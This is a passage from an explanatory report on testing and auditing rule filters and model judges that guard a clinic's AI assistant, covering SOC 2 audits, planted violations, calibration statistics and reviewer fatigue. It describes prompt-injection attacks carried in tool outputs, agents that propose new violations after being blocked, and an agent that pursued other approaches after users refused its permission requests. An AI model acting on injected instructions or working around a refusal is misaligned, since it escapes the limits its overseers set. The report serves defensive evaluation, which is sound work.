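  "time": "2026-10-06T14:32:07Z",
  "user": { "id": "u-31", "role": "front_desk" },
  "tool": "send_email",
  "to": "hr@northgate.example",
  "to_matches_file": false,
  "body_hash": "9f2c61d0...",
  "rule_set": "v41",
  "rule": "outside_recipient",
  "verdict": "escalate",
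  "alert_sent": "2026-10-06T14:32:09Z",
  "decided_by": "u-04",
  "decision": "reject",
  "decided_at": "2026-10-06T15:10:44Z",
  "previous_entry_hash": "41b7e8aa..."
}
```

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text, and in practice a different text gives a different hash. If the clinic keeps the draft email in a restricted store, the auditor can use `body_hash` to confirm that it is the draft the filter checked, so the log doesn't need to mention infusions. The last field holds the hash of the previous entry. If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The company should also keep the newest hash somewhere else, because otherwise someone could edit an entry and recalculate all the hashes after it.

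The auditor can check this entry in three steps:

1. Apply version 41 of the rule to the recorded address and confirm that the verdict should be "escalate".
2. Find the approval for version 41, and confirm that user `u-04` was the privacy officer on 6 October.
3. Search the mail server's own records and confirm that the email never went out.

An auditor who samples only the filter's log can't find an email that bypassed the filter, because that email has no entry. The auditor should therefore also sample sent emails from the mail server and check that each one has a log entry.

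### How a clean report can miss the harm

Suppose the software company drops `outside_recipient` because clinics complain about delays. Its new control is "The filter blocks outgoing emails that contain a social security number or card number." Over six months the filter blocks every such email, and the auditor finds no exceptions.

During the same period, the assistant writes to Northgate that "Dana is with us every Thursday until March". No rule covers the sentence, so the filter allows the email and logs it correctly. An auditor who samples that entry will find that the verdict is consistent with the rules. A log without violations also has statistical limits, but here even a complete log would show no violation, because the company never defined this disclosure as one.

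A SOC 2 auditor checks that the filter ran and also judges whether the controls meet the criteria. A careful auditor might object that a search for numbers doesn't protect health information. But the criteria are broad and the company may have left out the Privacy category, so whether anyone raises the objection depends heavily on the individual auditor.

The hospital can make this less likely by prohibiting the harm in its contract, for example with the clause "The assistant sends no patient information to an employer without the patient's signed consent." The company's controls have to support its commitments to customers, so the auditor then has a specific reason to look for a control on emails to employers.

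The hospital should also check which suppliers the report covers. KSM's *What's New With SOC 2* describes a subservice organisation as a supplier whose controls are necessary for the company to meet its commitments. The firm that hosts the language model could be one, since it receives patient data in the prompts. A SOC 2 report can include such a supplier or carve it out. If it carves out the model host, the hospital needs separate evidence about that firm.

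### The AICPA's proposals on AI

The current SOC 2 criteria date from 2017, and their points of focus date from October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared. In October 2026 the AICPA proposed a new version. As Umesh reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (2026), the proposal's new points of focus cover AI governance, monitoring of models, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, disclosure of AI-generated outputs, training data and automated decisions. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the new version, the criteria will apply to examinations beginning on or after 31 December 2027.

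The draft cuts the criteria from 61 to 50 but increases those on change management from one to three. Fitzgerald cites an analysis that found language about AI in 17 of the 50. For example, the draft mentions prompt injection under access controls, and outside models and plugins under vendor management. An auditor would have a clearer reason to ask how the company stops an email from taking control of its assistant.

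None of this sets a standard for filters. Points of focus remain optional, and according to the draft, guidance on applying the criteria to AI components is still being developed. The AICPA is also consulting on the criteria for system descriptions (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

A second project deals with agents directly. The AICPA has partnered with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the result as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard for AI agents. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that sells AIUC-1 assessments, says that an auditor reviews an agent's code, configuration and logs, and that AIUC tests the agent with thousands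 of adversarial prompts.

Such tests could expose a missing rule that a check of the stated controls would never reveal, but only if someone thinks of the harm. Northgate's letter about Dana Reyes is an ordinary question from an employer, so a collection of attacks might well contain nothing like it. KPMG had one of its own agents certified, and CFO Dive quotes the firm's Aisha Tahirkheli as saying that the certificate is evidence of rigour but doesn't eliminate risk.

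### The case for automated evidence

Auditors often test a sample because reading every record would take too long. Suppose the filter escalates 2,000 emails in six months, and a bug sends ten of them before the privacy officer has decided. If the auditor picks 25 at random, the chance of missing all ten is about

$$\left(1 - \frac{25}{2{,}000}\right)^{10} \approx 0.88$$

A program that compares all 2,000 entries with the mail server's records would find all ten, if both sets of records are complete. It could also run every night, so the company could fix the bug after the first email instead of learning about it at the end of the year.

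At AICPA Engage 2026, a conference for accountants, the maker of Aika presented a similar case for its audit tool, which uses AI to check whole sets of evidence and leaves some decisions to people. A talk by the tool's maker is weak evidence that Aika works well, but the argument for checking every record is still sound, especially for a filter, because code can already read its log.

### The case against relying on it

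A program can check every log entry and still apply the wrong test. If the company's tool only confirms that a log exists, it will pass a filter whose rules allow everything. CertPro, summarising AICPA guidance, reports that auditors should fit their tests to each organisation's circumstances. A tool that runs the same tests for hundreds of companies makes that harder.

The filter's log also can't be the only evidence that the filter works. If a bug lets an email skip the filter, the email usually isn't logged either, so a nightly check of the log would find nothing wrong.

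In March 2026, a dispute raised the more basic question of whether automated evidence is real. An anonymous group called DeepDelver accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance automation, of fabricating audit reports. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group claimed that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, with the same grammatical errors and only the company name and logo changed. DeepDelver's own post, *Delve* (2026), also alleges that Delve produced fake evidence and wrote conclusions for auditors who approved them without proper checks.

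Delve denied fabricating reports, and its chief executive called the allegations misleading, according to DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files*. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that the group's evidence included a leaked spreadsheet with links to draft reports. Similar wording in drafts is weak evidence of fraud because auditors often use templates. The allegation that drafts already contained the auditor's conclusions is much more serious, because an auditor can't know the result of a test before doing it. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on the certifications may be liable if the certifications are flawed.

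The AICPA was concerned about rushed reports before these allegations became public. In February 2026 its journal published "Promises of 'Fast and Easy' Threaten SOC Credibility". Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a plan to give more support from 1 June to accountants who review other firms' SOC 2 work. According to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026), changes to the general standards for such examinations, including stronger provisions on evidence, were still proposals in late August.

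The software company can still automate most of the collection if the auditor controls the tests. The auditor should choose which entries to examine, get the mail server's records directly and write the conclusions only after seeing the results. The auditor also shouldn't come from a firm that helped install the monitoring tool, because that firm would be checking its own work.

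## Testing the filter and covering what it misses

A SOC 2 auditor can confirm that the invented clinic's filter follows its rules. The clinic also needs to know how many harmful actions those rules let through, and who will deal with them.

### The test procedure

The clinic can test its filter in five steps:

1. List the harms each task could cause, without looking at the rules.
2. Plant violations of each kind, and give each one a permitted twin.
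3. Replay recordings of real work through the filter.
4. Count misses and false blocks separately for each harm.
5. Repeat the test whenever a tool, a rule or the model changes.

The clinic should list possible harms by going through a working day with a receptionist, a nurse and the privacy officer, and asking what harm a wrong recipient, a wrong patient or a missing reply would cause in each task. A list based on the rules would include only harms that somebody has already thought of.

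In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested a checker with eight rules on a simulated support desk that issues refunds. Mohammadi planted six kinds of fault, 50 of each, in otherwise correct runs. The checker caught every fault of four kinds but none of the other two, in which the agent fetched an order again instead of reading the refund policy, or added an invented promise to its reply. If the faults had been chosen by working from the eight rules, the test would have left out both of these kinds and the checker would have scored 100%.

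A permitted twin is the same action with one fact changed so that it becomes acceptable. If the violation is an email that gives Northgate the dates of Dana Reyes's visits, the twin is the same email sent after she has signed a consent form. A high catch rate may mean nothing unless the filter is also tested on twins. Mohammadi tested a language model that received only the customer's request and the final reply. Four kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, so the model had no way to detect them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of them, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often.

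The clinic also needs to test the filter on recordings of real work, which is less tidy than planted cases. Mohammadi later wrote a rule that required the tools to be called in a fixed order. It caught all 50 wrong lookups and raised no false alarms on the clean scripted runs, but it flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original checker had passed. The clinic can replay a month of its own calls through the filter, logging the results without blocking anything, and have someone read the calls it would have stopped.

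Suppose the clinic plants 50 violations and 50 twins for each of four harms, and gets these invented results:

| Harm | Violations let through | Permitted twins stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A front-desk user exports many patients' records | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Refunds exceed the daily cap | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| An email gives an employer a patient's visit dates | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| A receptionist opens a neighbour's file out of curiosity | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

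Overall, the filter misses 10% of the violations and stops 27.5% of the permitted actions, but neither figure describes any of the four harms. The result in the third row occurs because `outside_recipient` doesn't check for a signed consent, and adding that check would fix it. A similar check wouldn't fix the fourth row, because the 20 neighbours all had an appointment that week.

The code that evaluates the rules needs its own test. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) compared a rule evaluator with a separately written decision function on 200,000 random states, many with junk values in some fields, and the two always agreed. The paper also describes eight deliberately faulty evaluators, including one that let an action pass when a field was missing. Each failed at least one check, which is good evidence that the checks can find a bug.

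Scripted conversations test only a few of the ways an agent can go wrong. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to act as a customer of a simulated flight-booking agent and provoke breaches of its 20 policies. When fixed code counted the breaches, the trained model got the agent to breach 55% of the policies, compared with 5% for a fixed set of scripted conversations. Such a model can find new routes to a listed harm, but it's unlikely to reveal an unlisted one because its training rewards breaches of listed policies.

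Retesting after a rule change can be partly automated. The *Auto-Policy* project has a check that compares a new version of a policy with the old one. It rejected all 140 edits that loosened the policy and accepted all 16 that tightened it. But a new tool can weaken the filter even when the rules stay the same, so the clinic also has to repeat the planted violations.

### Why some tests find no violations

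Several published tests of fixed rules report zero violations. The zeros are correct, but they follow from the way the researchers counted. Let B be the set of actions that the filter blocks and V the set that the test counts as violations. The violations that remain are those in V but not in B:

$$V \setminus B = \varnothing \quad \text{whenever } V \subseteq B$$

If the test uses the filter's own conditions to define V, then V and B are the same set and the result is zero whatever the agent does. Hong and colleagues state that their zero holds by construction, and Kahani and colleagues write the same about C-Trace with a perfect detector. A zero still confirms that the filter ran on every call and that its code works. But the clinic needs the number of harmful actions outside B, which this test doesn't measure because V isn't the set of harmful actions.

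An independent measure gets its labels from somewhere other than the filter's conditions. Hong and colleagues' in-car benchmark has a separate score for whether each run followed the whole policy, based partly on a model judge. With the rules in place, that score rose from 0.83 to 0.97, so by this measure about 3% of runs still broke the policy. Some of those may be the judge's errors, and others may involve requirements that no rule enforced.

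In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) instead reviewed all 600 runs from five models by hand. In their tasks, the agent never receives the fact that decides whether an action breaks the policy. Their filter, which checks each action against a graph of the organisation's data, reached 93.0% accuracy on the human-reviewed labels. This result is more informative than a zero because the filter could have failed the test.

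A second set of rules is only partly independent of the first if both rest on the same reading of the policy. Yu and colleagues' compiled and hand-written airline rules, for example, both refused cabin upgrades that the policy allowed. At the clinic, the privacy officer could check a random sample of emails from the mail server against the patients' files and consent forms, without seeing the filter's verdicts.

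### How much a clean log proves

Suppose the privacy officer checks 3,000 randomly chosen actions that the filter allowed and finds no violations. If p is the true share of violations, the chance of such a clean sample is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. If the assistant takes a million actions, the clean sample is consistent with up to about 1,000 violations. The clinic would need about three million clean actions to lower the bound to one in a million.

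The bound is much weaker for a rare kind of action. If only 30 of the 3,000 actions were emails to employers, up to about 10% of such emails could be violations. The clinic should therefore take a separate sample for each serious harm, even if it then samples fewer harmless appointment reminders.

The calculation also assumes that the privacy officer recognises every violation. If she recognises only three in four, the bound rises to about 0.13%. The actions should come from many sessions, because 3,000 actions from 20 long sessions provide much less evidence than 3,000 from separate ones.

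False blocks have the same problem. The best judge in Mohammadi's test raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of runs contained a fault, between 55% and 100% of that judge's flags would be correct, which is too wide a range for a clinic to plan its staffing around.

### Choosing a threshold for a model judge

Some harms have no exact rule, such as an email that reveals treatment in ordinary words. The clinic may want a model judge for these. As with a detector, the clinic has to set a threshold for the judge's scores, and the filter stops every action that reaches it. Here are invented results for 100 violating and 100 permitted emails:

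| Judge's score | Violating emails | Permitted emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 5 | 14 |
| Medium | 20 | 15 | 1.3 |
| Low | 10 | 80 | 0.125 |

If the filter stops only emails with a high score, it misses 30% of the violations and wrongly stops 5% of the permitted emails. If it also stops those with a medium score, it misses 10% and wrongly stops 20%. To miss no violations, it would have to stop every email.

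The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, identifies the best possible trade-off. For an action about which the filter has information x, it uses the ratio in the table's last column:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{P(x \mid \text{violation})}{P(x \mid \text{permitted})}$$

The filter should block the actions with the highest likelihood ratios of violation to compliance first, and continue until the miss rate is low enough. *What Can Be Enforced?* applies the Neyman-Pearson lemma to agent filters to show that no other method using the same information, including a vote among several judges, can achieve fewer false blocks at the same miss rate. A better prompt may bring a poor judge closer to this limit, but only more information can change the limit.

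The paper tested one such piece of information, the source of the instruction, with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, one instruction came from the user, who had the authority to give it, and the other came from a tool's output, which had no authority. A judge that received only the call couldn't distinguish the two versions. When the judges also received the source, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call a higher risk score in 116 pairs, while one with 3 billion did so in only 15.

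To set the threshold, the clinic first chooses a miss rate δ that it can accept. It then collects n violations, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and uses the k-th lowest score as the threshold:

$$k = \lfloor (n+1)\,\delta \rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. With 99 violations and a target of 5%, k is 5, so the filter stops every action that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest violation. On average over many such calibrations, it will miss at most 5% of new violations if they resemble the ones in the sample. With only 18 violations, k is 0, and the method meets the target by blocking everything. Avoiding this with a target of 1% requires at least 99 violations.

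The paper tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, made up of 97 permitted instructions from users and 35 violations from attackers. Each calibration used only about half of the violations, which was too few to meet a 5% target miss rate unless the judges blocked everything. At a 10% target, a judge using Google's Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the permitted instructions. At 20%, it missed about 14% of the violations, though the true figure could be as high as 26%.

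None of the other 22 judges was reliably better than Gemma-2-9B, even though some were much larger. The sample was too small to show that they were equally good. The judges received only the text of each instruction, not the conversation or tool results, so a judge with the clinic's full action record might do much better. But the clinic would still need dozens of real or realistic violations of each kind before it could promise a low miss rate.

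### What the agent tries after a block

The calculation so far assumes that a verdict doesn't affect the next action. It often does, because the model receives the rejection and proposes something else. *What Can Be Enforced?* describes two agents that behave identically until something blocks them, after which one ends its work safely and the other proposes a new violation. Recordings made without the filter can't distinguish them, so the clinic also has to run its agent live with the filter on, in a copy of its systems.

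Repeated attempts also add up. If a judge misses a share β of violations and the agent makes H harmful attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - (1-\beta)^H$$

if the errors are independent. With a miss rate of 5% and ten attempts, that is about 40%. Similar attempts tend to get similar scores, so the real figure may be lower. The clinic can keep H small by ending the task after the second block and handing it to a person.

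The paper ran the same small agent on AgentDojo with and without a judge, in 949 runs each:

| Judge | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped most of the attacks by blocking most of the agent's work. On office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a judge, it cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%.

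A second test compared 389 matched pairs of runs. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only when it was off, and five succeeded only when it was on. For the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Some of the attacks that succeeded only with a judge on may be due to chance, since the agent's results varied a little between repeated runs. Even so, the clinic can't treat the number of blocked calls as the number of harms prevented.

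In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee described the same behaviour. After the interviewee refused several permission requests, the agent continued with another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set.

### How accurate judges are

In 2026, researchers tested model judges against human reviewers or deliberately planted faults, and the results varied widely. On Mishra and colleagues' flight-booking agent, people found violations in 20% of the cases they reviewed, while the model judge flagged 77%. The judge had 121 false positives and missed only four violations. In a filter, such a judge would let few violations through, but it would block so much permitted work that staff would probably switch it off. After this comparison, Mishra and colleagues rescored all their methods with fixed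 code.

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) found the opposite problem in their own company's food-ordering agent. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 test conversations, but the automatic pass-or-fail check flagged none of the conversations. The judge had often detected such problems, writing 114 notes about faulty confirmations or shopping carts in a set of 220 conversations. Its scoring form had no category for either, so 113 of the notes ended up under "brand voice", and the pass-or-fail check didn't use the judge's scores. The clinic should therefore plant a violation and follow it from the judge's score to the blocked call.

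Mohammadi's results were better. A model with 14 billion parameters, prompted to check every step, flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. But it caught only 18% of the invented promises, and nearly all of those it caught used the same sentence. A model with 8 billion parameters flagged every clean run, so it was useless as a judge with that prompt. The low catch rate for invented promises supports using fixed templates for the clinic's refund emails, because a judge may miss a promise of money nobody approved.

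A judge's verdict can also depend on the policy's wording. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes an agent that republished copyrighted health information. A DeepSeek model rated this safe in three identical tests, then rated it unsafe when the same policy began with its exception for authorised sharing. A judge therefore needs retesting when its instructions change, just as a filter does when a rule changes. A judge's error rate may also be higher on hostile input than the rate measured in testing.

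### What to escalate to a person

Human reviewers also make mistakes, and they make more when they have too much to review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31 of the 105, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so the user couldn't make an informed choice.

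Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were short of time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that reviewers also come to trust automated output too much and stop keeping track of the task. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity identify this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Microsoft argues that a person should review only actions with a higher impact or an uncertain verdict.

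Escalating more emails can even make the clinic less safe. Suppose the assistant proposes ten harmful emails a day. A narrow filter escalates 20 emails, seven of them harmful, and an alert reviewer catches 95% of those seven, or between six and seven. A broad filter escalates 500 emails, including all ten harmful ones, but a tired reviewer catches only half of the ten, or five. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a model of reviewer fatigue. It didn't observe real reviewers, so it's good evidence that the effect is possible but weak evidence for the best number of escalations.

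Human review is most useful when the reviewer can find out something the filter can't. The clinic's privacy officer can phone a court to check an order or ask Dana Reyes whether she wants her employer to have her dates. A reviewer who only reads the same email as the judge takes longer and has no more information. The clinic should therefore escalate an action when it can't be undone and a person can find out the fact that would settle the decision. The approval screen should show the recipient, the patient, the types of data and any consent on file, because a raw tool call is hard to assess quickly.

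The clinic can measure its reviewers the same way it measures the filter. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors to check whether people still catch them. The clinic could add one fake violation to every 50 escalations and block it in the mail system so it can never go out. If the privacy officer approves three of 30 fake violations, her miss rate is about 10%, and a rising rate means she needs fewer escalations or more help. The paper also recommends moving people between tasks and keeping oversight away from anyone who benefits from an approval, so the person at the clinic who wants an export shouldn't be the one who approves it.

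### Rules first or intent first

*What Can Be Enforced?* recommends writing a fixed rule for every condition that code can check and calibrating a judge for the rest. If a clinic applies its rules first, the judge can block more calls but can't allow one that a rule has blocked. Even if the judge badly misreads an email, the front desk still can't export patient records. Rules also take almost no compute, and staff can see exactly which condition blocked a call.

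Some vendors now start with the user's intent instead. Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP* describes the new version of Agent DLP, a tool for preventing data loss, that Bedrock Data announced in November 2026. The tool infers the business purpose of a task, compares the agent's actions with that purpose and with policies written in ordinary language, and then reviews the session as a whole. It can alert the security team, mask data or block the action.

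This approach has a serious argument behind it, because the same disclosure can be right for one purpose and wrong for another, and nobody can write rules in advance for everything a general assistant might do. Bruno Kurtic, Bedrock Data's chief executive, says that in early deployments the riskiest activity often matched no existing policy. In an independent test reported in one of the *AgentTrust* papers, a model judge was much more accurate than hand-written rules on unfamiliar cases.

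But the announcement gives no miss rate or false-block rate, so buyers can't compare the tool with a set of rules. Inferring intent also doesn't help when a harmful request looks like an ordinary one, as when a receptionist opens her neighbour's file. The tool can also detect when a name, a birth date and a diagnosis accumulate over a session, but this hardly requires inferring intent, since a rule with memory could do the same once a detector has marked them.

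Whether to apply rules or judge intent first depends mainly on how varied the agent's work is. For an office assistant with dozens of tools and no fixed tasks, judging intent first will probably catch more, although a few rules should still block some actions regardless of intent. The clinic's assistant has a handful of tools and a short list of recipients, so rules should come first.

### A decision table for the clinic's assistant

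Blocking actions can't enforce a duty to act, as *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) also points out. The table therefore includes a scheduled check as well as the filter's verdicts.

| Situation | Fixed response | What the rule can't settle | Who or what covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A front-desk user exports records | Block | Whether records managers export too much | Monthly review of all exports |
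| A refund is within the daily cap | Allow once the user has approved it on screen | Whether the clinic owes the money | Accounts staff check a sample |
| A refund exceeds the cap | Block | Whether this patient is owed more | A manager can issue it by hand |
| An email about a refund | Allow only the fixed template | Questions the template doesn't answer | Staff write the reply |
| Other email to a patient's address on file | Allow if she hasn't withdrawn consent to email | Whether the text mentions another patient | A detector and a calibrated judge, which can only escalate |
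| Visit dates to an employer | Allow the fixed template if she has signed a consent | Whether the signature is hers | Staff check it when they record the consent |
| Any other email to an unfamiliar outside address | Escalate | Whether the disclosure is appropriate | The privacy officer, with planted tests |
| A police request or court order | Escalate | Whether the order is genuine | The privacy officer phones the court |
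| A staff member opens the file of a patient due within a week | Allow | Why they opened it | Random review of lookups |
| A staff member opens any other file | Allow and mark for review | Why they opened it | The privacy officer asks within a day |
| A stranger asks about a patient | Send to an assistant without patient data | Whether the stranger has a right to know | Staff, after an identity check |
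| A request for records has no reply by day eight | Scheduled job alerts staff | What the reply should contain | The records team |
| The model calls a tool that has no rule | Block | Whether the tool is safe | An engineer and the privacy officer write and test a rule |
| The filter blocks a second call in one task | End the task | What the agent was trying to do | A person reads the whole run |
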